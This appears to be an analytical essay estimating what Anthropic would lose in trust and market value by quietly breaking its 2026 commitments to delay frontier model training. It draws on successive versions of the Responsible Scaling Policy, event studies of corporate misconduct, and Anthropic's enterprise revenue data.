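# What Anthropic Would Lose by Breaking a Public Commitment to Pause

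## What Anthropic promised and what would count as breaking it

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its own systems. Its central promise was that Anthropic would not train or release a dangerous model until it had safety measures strong enough for that model.

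Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the RSP took effect. It replaced the promise with a commitment to delay in certain situations that depend on its competitors. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei also announced some voluntary measures. The best known moves the training of Anthropic's next model from November to January.

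The RSP is voluntary, so the main thing that might hold Anthropic to a pause is the prospect of reputational loss. This means the value it would lose because customers, staff, investors or officials trusted it less, not including fines and damages. People can only lose trust over a broken promise if they can tell what the promise was, so the RSP's wording matters, and it has changed a lot.

### The promise of 2023 and how it worked

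A pause commitment is a public promise to stop or delay the training or release of more capable models when the company fails to meet stated safety conditions. The 2023 policy contained a strong one. In version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) the company summed it up as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The promise covered training as well as release, and it held whatever rivals did. Anthropic confirmed the latter point when it gave the promise up. The old policy, it wrote in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". (A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached.)

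The trigger was a test result. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale of rising strictness, and tested each new model to see which level it needed. From version 2.0, in October 2024, it named specific dangerous abilities as "Capability Thresholds" and attached required safeguards to each. Version 2.1 had four:

- helping people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
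- giving substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state
- doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic
- dramatically speeding up the development of AI itself

If Anthropic could not show that a model was comfortably below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

The restriction would end once the safeguards were in place. For the weapons threshold concerning states, Anthropic expected to need a level called ASL-4, but had not yet worked out what that level would involve. The commitment also always allowed remedies short of a full stop. If safeguards were late, Anthropic said in version 2.1, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, gave weakening the model on purpose and postponing its release as examples.

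Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and chose the remedy. It could also rewrite the policy. Under the amendment rule in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees Anthropic set up to keep the company to its mission. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. So nobody outside the company has a veto, and the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic describes its governance commitments since version 3.0 as similar to those in the earlier policy.

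Anthropic used this freedom often. In version 2.0, it replaced board-approved tests fixed in advance with a more general duty to argue that a model was safe enough, and it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In version 2.2, in May 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Some of the reasons Anthropic gave for these changes are good. For instance, it found that testing every three months pushed its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. None of the revisions changed the core promise, which Anthropic explicitly reaffirmed in its summary of version 2.0.

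### The conditional delay that replaced it

Version 3.0 of the policy changed the commitment to pause. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but said it wanted to prepare for it. It split the policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever others do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it will not commit to following alone.

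The remaining part of the pause commitment is in an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, and may well have amended it again since. The wording below is from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

In the first situation, Anthropic is ahead. It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", and it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" to get one. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

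In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or with one on the way, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay development and deployment until it can. The appendix also covers a single competitor adopting a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. In that case, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" but says it will not necessarily delay anything.

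Much depends on the phrase "highly capable", which Anthropic applies to a model that crosses its policy's threshold for automated research. That happens if either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. For the second test, Anthropic looks for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. Anthropic has redefined the threshold twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

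Anthropic may be close to the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in November 2026 at the company's invitation. According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI doing AI research. These estimates give some support to the argument that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, but they don't settle it, because well-specified tasks are narrower than the "aggregate capabilities" in Anthropic's definition and the baseline is different.

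Such a reader would have trouble with the other half of the condition, the clear evidence that no competitor is close. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months counts as "soon", then by his account Anthropic does not have the lead that the appendix requires, and the promise to delay never takes effect. The promise about careful competitors is no easier to trigger, because one careless rival is enough to cancel it.

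The case that first worried Anthropic, in which a rival with weak safeguards is close behind, falls between the two promises. Anthropic has said only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in that case, and it added language to this effect in April. If it goes ahead, it must still follow some procedures. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from its models. When its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, Anthropic must explain in the report how it compares with those rivals, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Skipping the required approval would be a clear breach of procedure.

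### The measures of November 2026

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November does not seem to come from the appendix. He described it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant paragraph. Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training its next generation of models. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its makers intend, and security here mainly means preventing theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The company therefore delayed pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

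The pause covers only one training run. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that existing models stayed on sale and smaller-scale internal research continues.

Reports differ on whether Amodei committed to extending the delay in January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his condition for a longer delay: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." Johnson writes that Amodei *could* extend the delay on that condition, which leaves it optional, while the Associated Press reported that he *will*, which is close to a promise. In both versions, Anthropic itself judges whether its progress is satisfactory.

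Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story, reports that the pause covers new advanced models in general, whereas Business Today reports that the company is postponing only some of them. If Business Today is right, Anthropic could release a new model in the next few months without breaking its promise. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the latter only to vetted organisations.

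Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt and can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company.

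The rest of the package is mostly about staff and security. The Responsible Scaling Officer signs off a risk assessment before each more powerful training run. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors inside the company with access close to an employee's. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, and that over 100 more employees are joining the dozens who had already moved to safety projects. Amodei presents all this as first steps which Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in general, but says that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop".

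Investors already knew some of this. On 26 October Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In the risk factors section, the company disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. The quotations come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on the essay. Both that commentary and Freedom Bunker treat the two delays as one.

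They are probably right. A run planned for November had not started by 26 October, so Anthropic could already have decided to move it. Six weeks is more than a month, and both explanations include weight security. The essay also gives alignment as a reason, but that is a small difference. It would be stranger if Anthropic had delayed two different frontier models in one autumn. Still, this is an inference from matching details, and Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed it.

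If the inference is correct, Anthropic made the decision before it went public and told investors about it five weeks before the essay. That would make it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay afterwards for effect. It would also give the delay some legal weight because, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### Which of these statements Anthropic could break

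These texts differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. A promise binds the company outright, and a conditional promise binds it once the condition is met. When Anthropic states an intention, it tells people what to expect, but it can drop the intention by saying so. A report of a past act can be true or false, but it doesn't commit the company to anything.

| What Anthropic has said | Kind of statement | What would breach it |
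|---|---|---|
| It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Promise | Six months pass without one |
| It will publish any change to the RSP by the day the change takes effect | Promise | Anthropic follows a new rule while the old text is still up |
| It will delay if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong safety argument | Conditional promise | It carries on while still believing that it has a significant lead |
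| It will match careful competitors, or delay until it can | Conditional promise | It carries on below their standard, knowing that all of them have contained the risk |
| It would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible | Conditional promise, in an essay | Its leaders reach that belief and carry on |
| It will start pre-training the next model in January, or later if progress disappoints | Stated intention | It starts early, or starts in January while privately dissatisfied, and does not say so |
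| It is holding back general release of new frontier models until misuse detection improves | Stated intention | It releases a model covered by the hold, without the improvement and without explanation |
| It waits 14 days before a new frontier model helps to build the next | Stated intention, as an experiment | It uses the model for capabilities research on day five while the rule stands |
| It moved the start of pre-training from November; it fixed 18,000 security issues | Report of past acts | The statement is false |

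The unconditional promises in the table are about publishing documents. Anthropic no longer makes an unconditional promise to stop training or releasing models. Its conditional promises to stop depend on what it believes about its lead, its rivals or the feasibility of safe AI. Because a company can hold a convenient belief in good faith, these promises are hard to break, and a breach would be even harder to detect.

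By contrast, Anthropic may abandon the November measures whenever it likes, but while they last they are fairly concrete, since they specify a date (January) and a number of days (14). If an outsider learned that pre-training had begun in December, while the measures still applied, they could tell that Anthropic had violated them without knowing what anyone there believed. Outsiders may have no way to learn this, but a violation would still be easier to identify than with the stronger kind of statement.

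### Halt, open revision, quiet breach

When a pause falls due, because the safety conditions have failed and the commitment applies, Anthropic has three options.

Anthropic can halt, as it did briefly in February 2025, under version 2 of the policy. It was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when members of its safety team warned Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Although competitors were rushing to release models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, Amodei held the release for further tests. Infobae reports that after almost a week the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful. A longer halt on release followed in 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic had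 held back its Mythos model for four months on safety grounds. Tech Trenches dates that hold from February to June, mostly after Anthropic had dropped the 2023 promise, so the company will evidently sometimes stop without a firm promise to do so.

Alternatively, Anthropic can revise the commitment openly, by publicly changing or withdrawing it before acting against it. It did this with Version 3.0, when it said what it was dropping and why. By its own account, the situation it feared had not yet come about.

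The 2023 policy also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had published no such definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated". Anthropic also objected that its policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, and Obsolete answered that the original promise had included detailed warning-sign tests as well. The main version history did not flag the change to this promise, which appeared in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page. The changelog in version 3.4 does list it, under March 2025. By the definition above, this was an open revision, but few people would have noticed it.

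The remaining option is a quiet breach, in which Anthropic acts against a commitment without saying so and leaves the commitment standing in public. As a hypothetical example, not an allegation, suppose a competitor releases a much stronger model in the second week of December. Anthropic starts its delayed pre-training run a few days later, with the new security work unfinished, and doesn't correct the January date. If Amodei had announced the earlier start beforehand, the run would have been an open revision.

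A less blatant breach is easier to imagine. Anthropic has said that smaller-scale research will continue during the delay, but the press accounts of the announcement give no size limit for a small run. A team could start with an experiment that everyone considers permitted and keep adding computing power through December without anyone ever deciding to break the commitment.

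## What broken promises have cost companies, including Anthropic in February 2026

Nobody has yet publicly caught an AI company secretly breaking a promise to pause, so any estimate of what that would cost has to start from other kinds of misconduct. Economists have studied how share prices changed after companies turned out to have falsified their accounts, broken environmental law or mistreated bank customers. They estimate that damaged trust cost these companies anywhere from nothing measurable to roughly a quarter of their value, and the size of the loss seems to depend largely on whom the company hurt.

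### How to separate lost trust from fines

When misconduct comes out, the company's share price usually falls. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, and some of it just reflects the fine that investors expect. An event study tries to strip these out. The economist estimates how the share normally moves with the market, then calculates an "abnormal return" for the days around the news:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

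R is the share's actual return and M is the market's return. The economist uses past prices to estimate α and β, which describe how the share usually behaves. If α is zero, β is 1, and the share falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, the abnormal return is −3%, which the economist attributes to the news.

The economist then subtracts the company's fines and compensation payments, and the remainder is the estimated reputational loss. In theory, it reflects what investors expect to happen next, such as customers leaving or lenders charging more. In practice, it also includes any cost the economist failed to subtract, so "lost trust" is a slightly inaccurate name for it.

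When a company has falsified its accounts, the calculation needs one more step, because the share price was already too high. For example, a company worth $100 million might invent profits that raise its market value to $110 million. When the truth comes out, its market value drops to $70 million. Of that $40 million fall, $10 million only corrects the inflated price, and would have happened even if everybody forgave the company at once. If fines and settlements come to $4 million, the reputational loss is the remaining $26 million.

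### Heavy losses for false accounts, almost none for pollution

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that US federal authorities began between 1978 and 2002. The 384 firms with enough data lost an average of 38% of their value, counting only the days on which news of the case came out. Together they lost $152.5 billion. Legal penalties explain 8.8% of this loss and the correction of false figures another 24.5%, which leaves 66.6% for reputation. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

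The last figure includes some things other than trust, such as the time managers spent on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls. But Karpoff and colleagues mostly made choices that would shrink it. For instance, they counted each firm's largest write-off as a correction of its false accounts, even though many write-offs have innocent causes. Reputation made up an even larger share of the loss, 73%, among the 194 firms that survived. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the firms that failed or left the stock exchange during the process, about half of the total, whose shares might have collapsed anyway.

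Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters also lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties would explain. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the paper covers 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% over the two days measured around the first press report of an allegation. In the 148 cases with a recorded fine, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, while the shares lost only 0.62%. When the economists excluded cases that newspapers first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss appeared reputational, but they couldn't distinguish that fifth from zero. Larger fines came with larger losses, and the type of harm made little difference.

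That sample ended before social media and before most sustainable investing, so perhaps people care more about pollution now. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, checked. They reproduced the original result and then repeated the analysis on more recent cases, where the reputational penalty was again insignificant on average. (Wehrly worked on both papers, so this is not a fully independent test.)

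Comparing accounting fraud with pollution is a bit crude, since the two differ in many ways besides the victim. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compares cases with different victims within one country and almost entirely under one regulator. Until about 2011, British financial regulators normally announced the misconduct and the penalty together, after they had finished a case. British investors also rarely sued afterwards. This removes much of the guesswork in the American studies, where bad news comes out over years.

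Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements from 2001 to January 2011. They kept those about listed companies or their subsidiaries, then excluded cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown, the company had changed hands or something else had happened to it at the same time. This left 40 cases. In 26 of them, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by misselling mortgage products or telling shareholders bad news late. In the other 14, it had wronged outsiders, mostly by failing to report transactions or follow money-laundering rules.

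| Misconduct | Study | Cases | Average change in share price | Estimated reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts, US | Karpoff and colleagues | 384 | −38% | Two-thirds of all the money lost |
| Environmental violations, US | Karpoff and colleagues | 478, of which 148 with fines | −1.69% at the first report of an allegation | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Wrongs against customers or investors, UK | Armour and colleagues | 26 | −2.62% | 2.31% of market value |
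| Wrongs against outsiders, UK | Armour and colleagues | 14 | +0.24%, not significant | None detected |

Fines cannot explain the gap between the two British groups, because companies that wronged outsiders paid slightly larger fines. Investors also don't seem to have been reacting only to the end of profits from a banned activity. Among companies that wronged their customers or investors, the loss was no larger when the misconduct had clearly been making money.

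The British result has some weaknesses. Fourteen cases is a small sample, and a bank that files its transaction reports badly is unlikely to outrage the public. The customer effect also shrinks as the economists put back the cases they had excluded. With 80 cases, the fall is 1.32% instead of 2.62%, and whether it is statistically significant depends on the test. The paper's headline figure, that reputational losses are nearly nine times the fines, leaves out compensation. Including it lowers the ratio to about five.

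Still, the direction is the same in every version of the sample, and it matches the American studies. The usual explanation is that a damaged reputation hurts a company through people who can change how they deal with it. A cheated customer can leave or demand a discount, whereas someone who lives downstream from a factory may never have bought anything from it. Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders, since the market barely punishes it.

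### Whom a breached pause would hurt

Breaking a commitment to pause would mainly endanger people who buy nothing from Anthropic. The 2023 promise was meant to protect the public from catastrophes such as a biological attack planned with an AI model's help. A company that uses Claude to write software might even benefit, because it would get a better model sooner. If Anthropic fits the pattern, it would lose very little.

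There are a few reasons to expect more than that.

Most importantly, a quiet breach would involve deceit as well as danger. A polluter usually hasn't told its customers anything false about its pollution, but Anthropic would have told everyone it was pausing when it wasn't. Customers might reasonably wonder what else was untrue, including its promises about how it handles their data. The studies classify cases by who was harmed, and none of the four groups in the table isolates cases in which a company misleads its own customers about a danger to strangers. The large losses for false accounts suggest that deceit can be very expensive, but in those cases the people deceived were also the ones who lost money.

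Investors were not obviously victims while Anthropic was private and said little to them in public. Now that the shares trade and Anthropic has disclosed a training delay in its S-1, a false statement about the delay could deceive shareholders directly. But the lie would hide that the company is further ahead than it claimed, which might be good news for profits, unlike the bad news hidden in an accounting fraud. Shareholders could be annoyed about the lie and worried about lawsuits while still expecting to make more money.

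Anthropic also resembles the companies that suffered the largest reputational losses in the accounting study. Karpoff and colleagues found larger losses at firms that did research and development or had many intangible assets, presumably because their partners rely more on promises that can't be written into a contract. That describes an AI laboratory fairly well. The evidence is fairly weak, though. Both effects just miss the usual 5% significance level when the economists measure the reputational loss as a share of the total loss, and only the research effect reaches it when they measure the loss in dollars.

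Anthropic's size, however, suggests that it would lose a smaller fraction of its value. Armour and colleagues found that larger companies lost proportionally less, perhaps because investors already knew more about them. The average company in their study had a market value of about £23 billion, a small fraction of Anthropic's. This finding also did not hold in some of their checks.

Breaking a commitment to pause seems more like polluting than like falsifying accounts, though deceit is the main reason to doubt the comparison. A loss of a few percent therefore seems more plausible than a loss of 25%, unless the breach also revealed that Anthropic had lied to customers or shareholders about something that cost them money. This is a judgement about which past cases are most similar, and nobody has measured it.

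### Smaller promises that AI companies broke

AI companies have broken safety promises before, with little visible commercial damage. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, set up to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to that much. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, had resigned and complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. He soon joined Anthropic. That October, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, far more than at the start of the year.

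The researchers on the team had relied most directly on OpenAI's promise, and the company's visible loss was that some of them left. Customers had lost nothing and do not seem to have reacted. This is only one case, but it is what one would expect from the event studies.

Google had promised governments that it would publish safety information about its major models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and it published a short one about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing it of breaking its word. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company, so in principle an event study could measure the effect on its share price. But President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, between the release and the report, and share prices everywhere fell so sharply that any effect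 of the late report would be undetectable.

Anthropic also let its promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 lapse. This was more than a technicality because Anthropic's staff had used the promise to answer critics. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the 2023 policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear, citing among other things the commitment to develop conditions that would halt scaling after ASL-3. He called such criticism "exceedingly lazy takes".

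In September 2025, after Anthropic's ASL-4 promise had lapsed, investors valued the company at $183 billion, about three times its valuation that spring. Whether they didn't know about the promise or knew and didn't care, its lapse did little to hurt Anthropic's standing with them.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic's February 2026 change to its safety policy is the closest test, because it concerned the policy's central promise and almost everyone who follows AI heard about it. TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping the policy's main pledge, and most other coverage described it the same way.

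Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models. He did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments while AI was advancing so quickly and competitors were "blazing ahead". Version 3.0 contains the same collective action argument. Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the new version inside Anthropic, gave a somewhat different reason. He thought making specific commitments in advance had been a mistake because nobody knew enough to choose them well, and a company could easily end up bound to something burdensome that did little for safety. He also thought governments and the public had shown much less interest in slowing AI down than he had hoped. He wrote that the situation might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear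 power. Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the original promise, and even critics agreed that he had never described it as firmly as some of his colleagues did.

Kaplan's argument depends on what rivals do, while Karnofsky's would apply to some extent even if Anthropic had no rivals. Both men argue that pausing under the old rules would have done little good, but neither argument addresses the complaint that people had believed the promise and acted on it.

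### The people who had relied on it

Mowshowitz argued at length that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make it harder for anyone to trust the company or coordinate with it. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them so that they could not back out later. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers.

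Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, thought Anthropic had gained from the promise by using it to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. He thought it plausible, though he could not confirm it, that Anthropic had also used the promise to win over safety-minded investors.

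Anthropic's basic reply was that the policy had always been open to revision, and Habryka conceded that its text said so. Hubinger maintained that he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they could never move. Karnofsky said he had always expected fundamental changes to a first attempt at a new kind of policy. He guessed that there was some truth to the claims that people had relied on it, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom.

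Version 2 of the policy also contained an escape clause. If a competitor had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own models would then add little risk. It would also acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. So the old promise was a little less absolute than Anthropic's later summary of it. But the clause applied only in response to a competitor, and under version 3 Anthropic may pass the threshold first.

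The most informative response came from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the new version. He accepted that much of the original text, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3 reflects. He thought this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism, and he included himself. He said the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He would not comment on fundraising. He had little reason to exaggerate, so his account is good evidence that some people relied on the promise, though not of how many.

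If they did, employees, recruits and members of the AI safety community have the strongest grievance. Employees and recruits deal directly with Anthropic and can punish it by leaving or turning down a job. Others in the safety community can mostly only complain. Ordinary customers are nearly absent from the dispute.

Even most of the angry critics did not want Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it unworkable and said abandoning it was right, although he also thought people should hold Anthropic accountable for having promised it. Mowshowitz wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause purely because it had once said it would. This probably softened the reaction, since it is hard to organise a boycott over a decision you agree with.

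Mowshowitz also noticed that Karnofsky treated the outcry over broken commitments as another reason not to make hard commitments. But the prospect of an outcry had given those commitments their force, since nobody else was going to enforce them. If a company responds to reputational risk by promising less, critics who punish broken promises more harshly can end up with fewer promises. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for not taking safety seriously at all.

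### What the February change cost, and why a quiet breach is different

Investors did not visibly penalize Anthropic for whatever trust it lost. A funding round in February valued the company at $380 billion, and by May its valuation had risen to $965 billion, about two and a half times as much.

The change may still have cost Anthropic money. If Anthropic had suffered the average reputational loss of the British companies that wronged their customers or investors, which was 2.31%, it would have lost about $8.8 billion of its $380 billion valuation. That is only 1.5% of the $585 billion that the valuation gained by May, so two funding rounds three months apart cannot show whether the loss happened. Part of the gain may also just be the new investors' own cash, which private valuations normally include.

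Revenue was already growing very fast before February, so any customers who left over the policy would be hard to detect among the new ones. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also came to a head that week. The dispute could have raised or lowered the company's value, because it put government business at risk but also won Anthropic admirers. Mowshowitz, for example, credited Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in the dispute, in the same post in which he accused it of breaking its promises. Armour and colleagues excluded five cases from their sample because other news about the company appeared within a day of the announcement, and the same rule would exclude February 2026.

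It is also unclear how much investors had trusted the promise to begin with, and a share price only reacts to surprises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said he had never given the policy any credence, and another critic said the weakening was already "priced in". If investors were equally cynical, the news gave them no reason to revalue the company. Many of Anthropic's own staff were not surprised either, because according to Thomas they had been able to read similar drafts for at least three months.

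Outside safety ratings might reflect damage that a valuation doesn't. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, ranked Anthropic first in December 2025, although with only a C+. SaferAI, another nonprofit, lowered its score for Anthropic after the October 2024 policy revision, so raters do react when a company publicly weakens its rules. But they rely mostly on what companies publish or tell them, so Anthropic would keep its grade after an undisclosed breach until somebody found out.

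The biggest difference is that Anthropic announced the February change. Mowshowitz, a critic, thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, and wrote that breaking them officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. Thomas, who defended Anthropic, said that people should loudly criticise it if it ever failed to follow its published policies. So people on both sides would regard a quiet breach as worse, and if one came out it would presumably harm Anthropic more than the February change did. We don't know how much more, and we can't use the harm from February as a minimum because that is unknown too.

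Anthropic may be able to win some of this trust back. Mowshowitz promised in April that if Anthropic paused for an extended period, at significant cost to itself, he would say publicly that he had been wrong about the company. It is unclear whether a six-week delay to one training run would qualify. But if trust recovers when Anthropic does something expensive, the company now has more to lose from a quiet breach than it had in the spring, particularly a breach of the delay itself.

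The loss from Anthropic's next broken promise should be easier to measure because its shares now have a daily price, but good data will take a while to build up. Armour and colleagues used 260 days of past returns to work out how each share normally moved, and Anthropic only listed on 19 November 2026. For a breach exposed this winter, an economist would have to use a cruder method, such as assuming that the share moves one for one with the market. Newly listed shares tend to be volatile, so a loss of 2% or 3% could easily go unnoticed, although a loss on the scale of the accounting frauds would be obvious.

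## What enterprise customers would do

A business that buys Claude expects Anthropic to protect its data, keep the service running and supply models that behave as described. It may also expect the company to keep its promises about catastrophic risk. Breaking a commitment to pause would directly violate only this last expectation. Anthropic would lose revenue if buyers care about those promises for their own sake, or if the breach made them doubt what Anthropic tells them about their data and its products.

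### How easily customers could leave

Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a small share of its customers. According to S-1 figures that Financial Express reported, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the 12 months to 30 September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. About 250 brought in at least $10 million. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the total from the 11,900 at $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue in that period. The remaining 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers.

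Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and no customer supplied more than 10%. Revenue for those months was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, so the five spent roughly $8.3 billion, or $1.7 billion each on average. Anthropic did not name them, but Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*, citing the Financial Times, describes Meta and Microsoft as significant customers. Both companies also build their own AI tools.

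Most customers pay for what they use. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* puts consumption-based revenue at 83% of the total in the first half of 2026. Anthropic usually charges by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said the revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual". An unhappy customer can therefore send half its requests to another company's model and lower its bill the same month, without canceling anything.

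Many customers could switch to another company's model without needing a new supplier. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude this way while developing competing models. Some large customers have already installed an alternative. Blocks and Files' *Snowflake leans into Claude with $200M Anthropic spend as growth holds* (2025) reports that the data company Snowflake agreed to buy $200 million of services from Anthropic weeks after arranging to offer Google's Gemini models to its 12,600 customers.

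The work of switching models, however, would discourage customers from leaving. A company that has built software around Claude has written instructions for it, connected it to internal systems and tested its output, and would have to redo much of this for another model. Customers are also using more of Anthropic's products. In the third quarter, more than half of those spending at least $100,000 used both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its applications, compared with about 30% at the end of 2025.

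ITPro cites a survey of 500 US executives by Zapier, an automation company, in which 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor switched off the service tomorrow. That figure probably overstates how hard it would be to leave Claude, because a customer that chose to leave could do so gradually. But it suggests that few large users would leave Claude in the week of a scandal. They would be more likely to move new projects elsewhere first.

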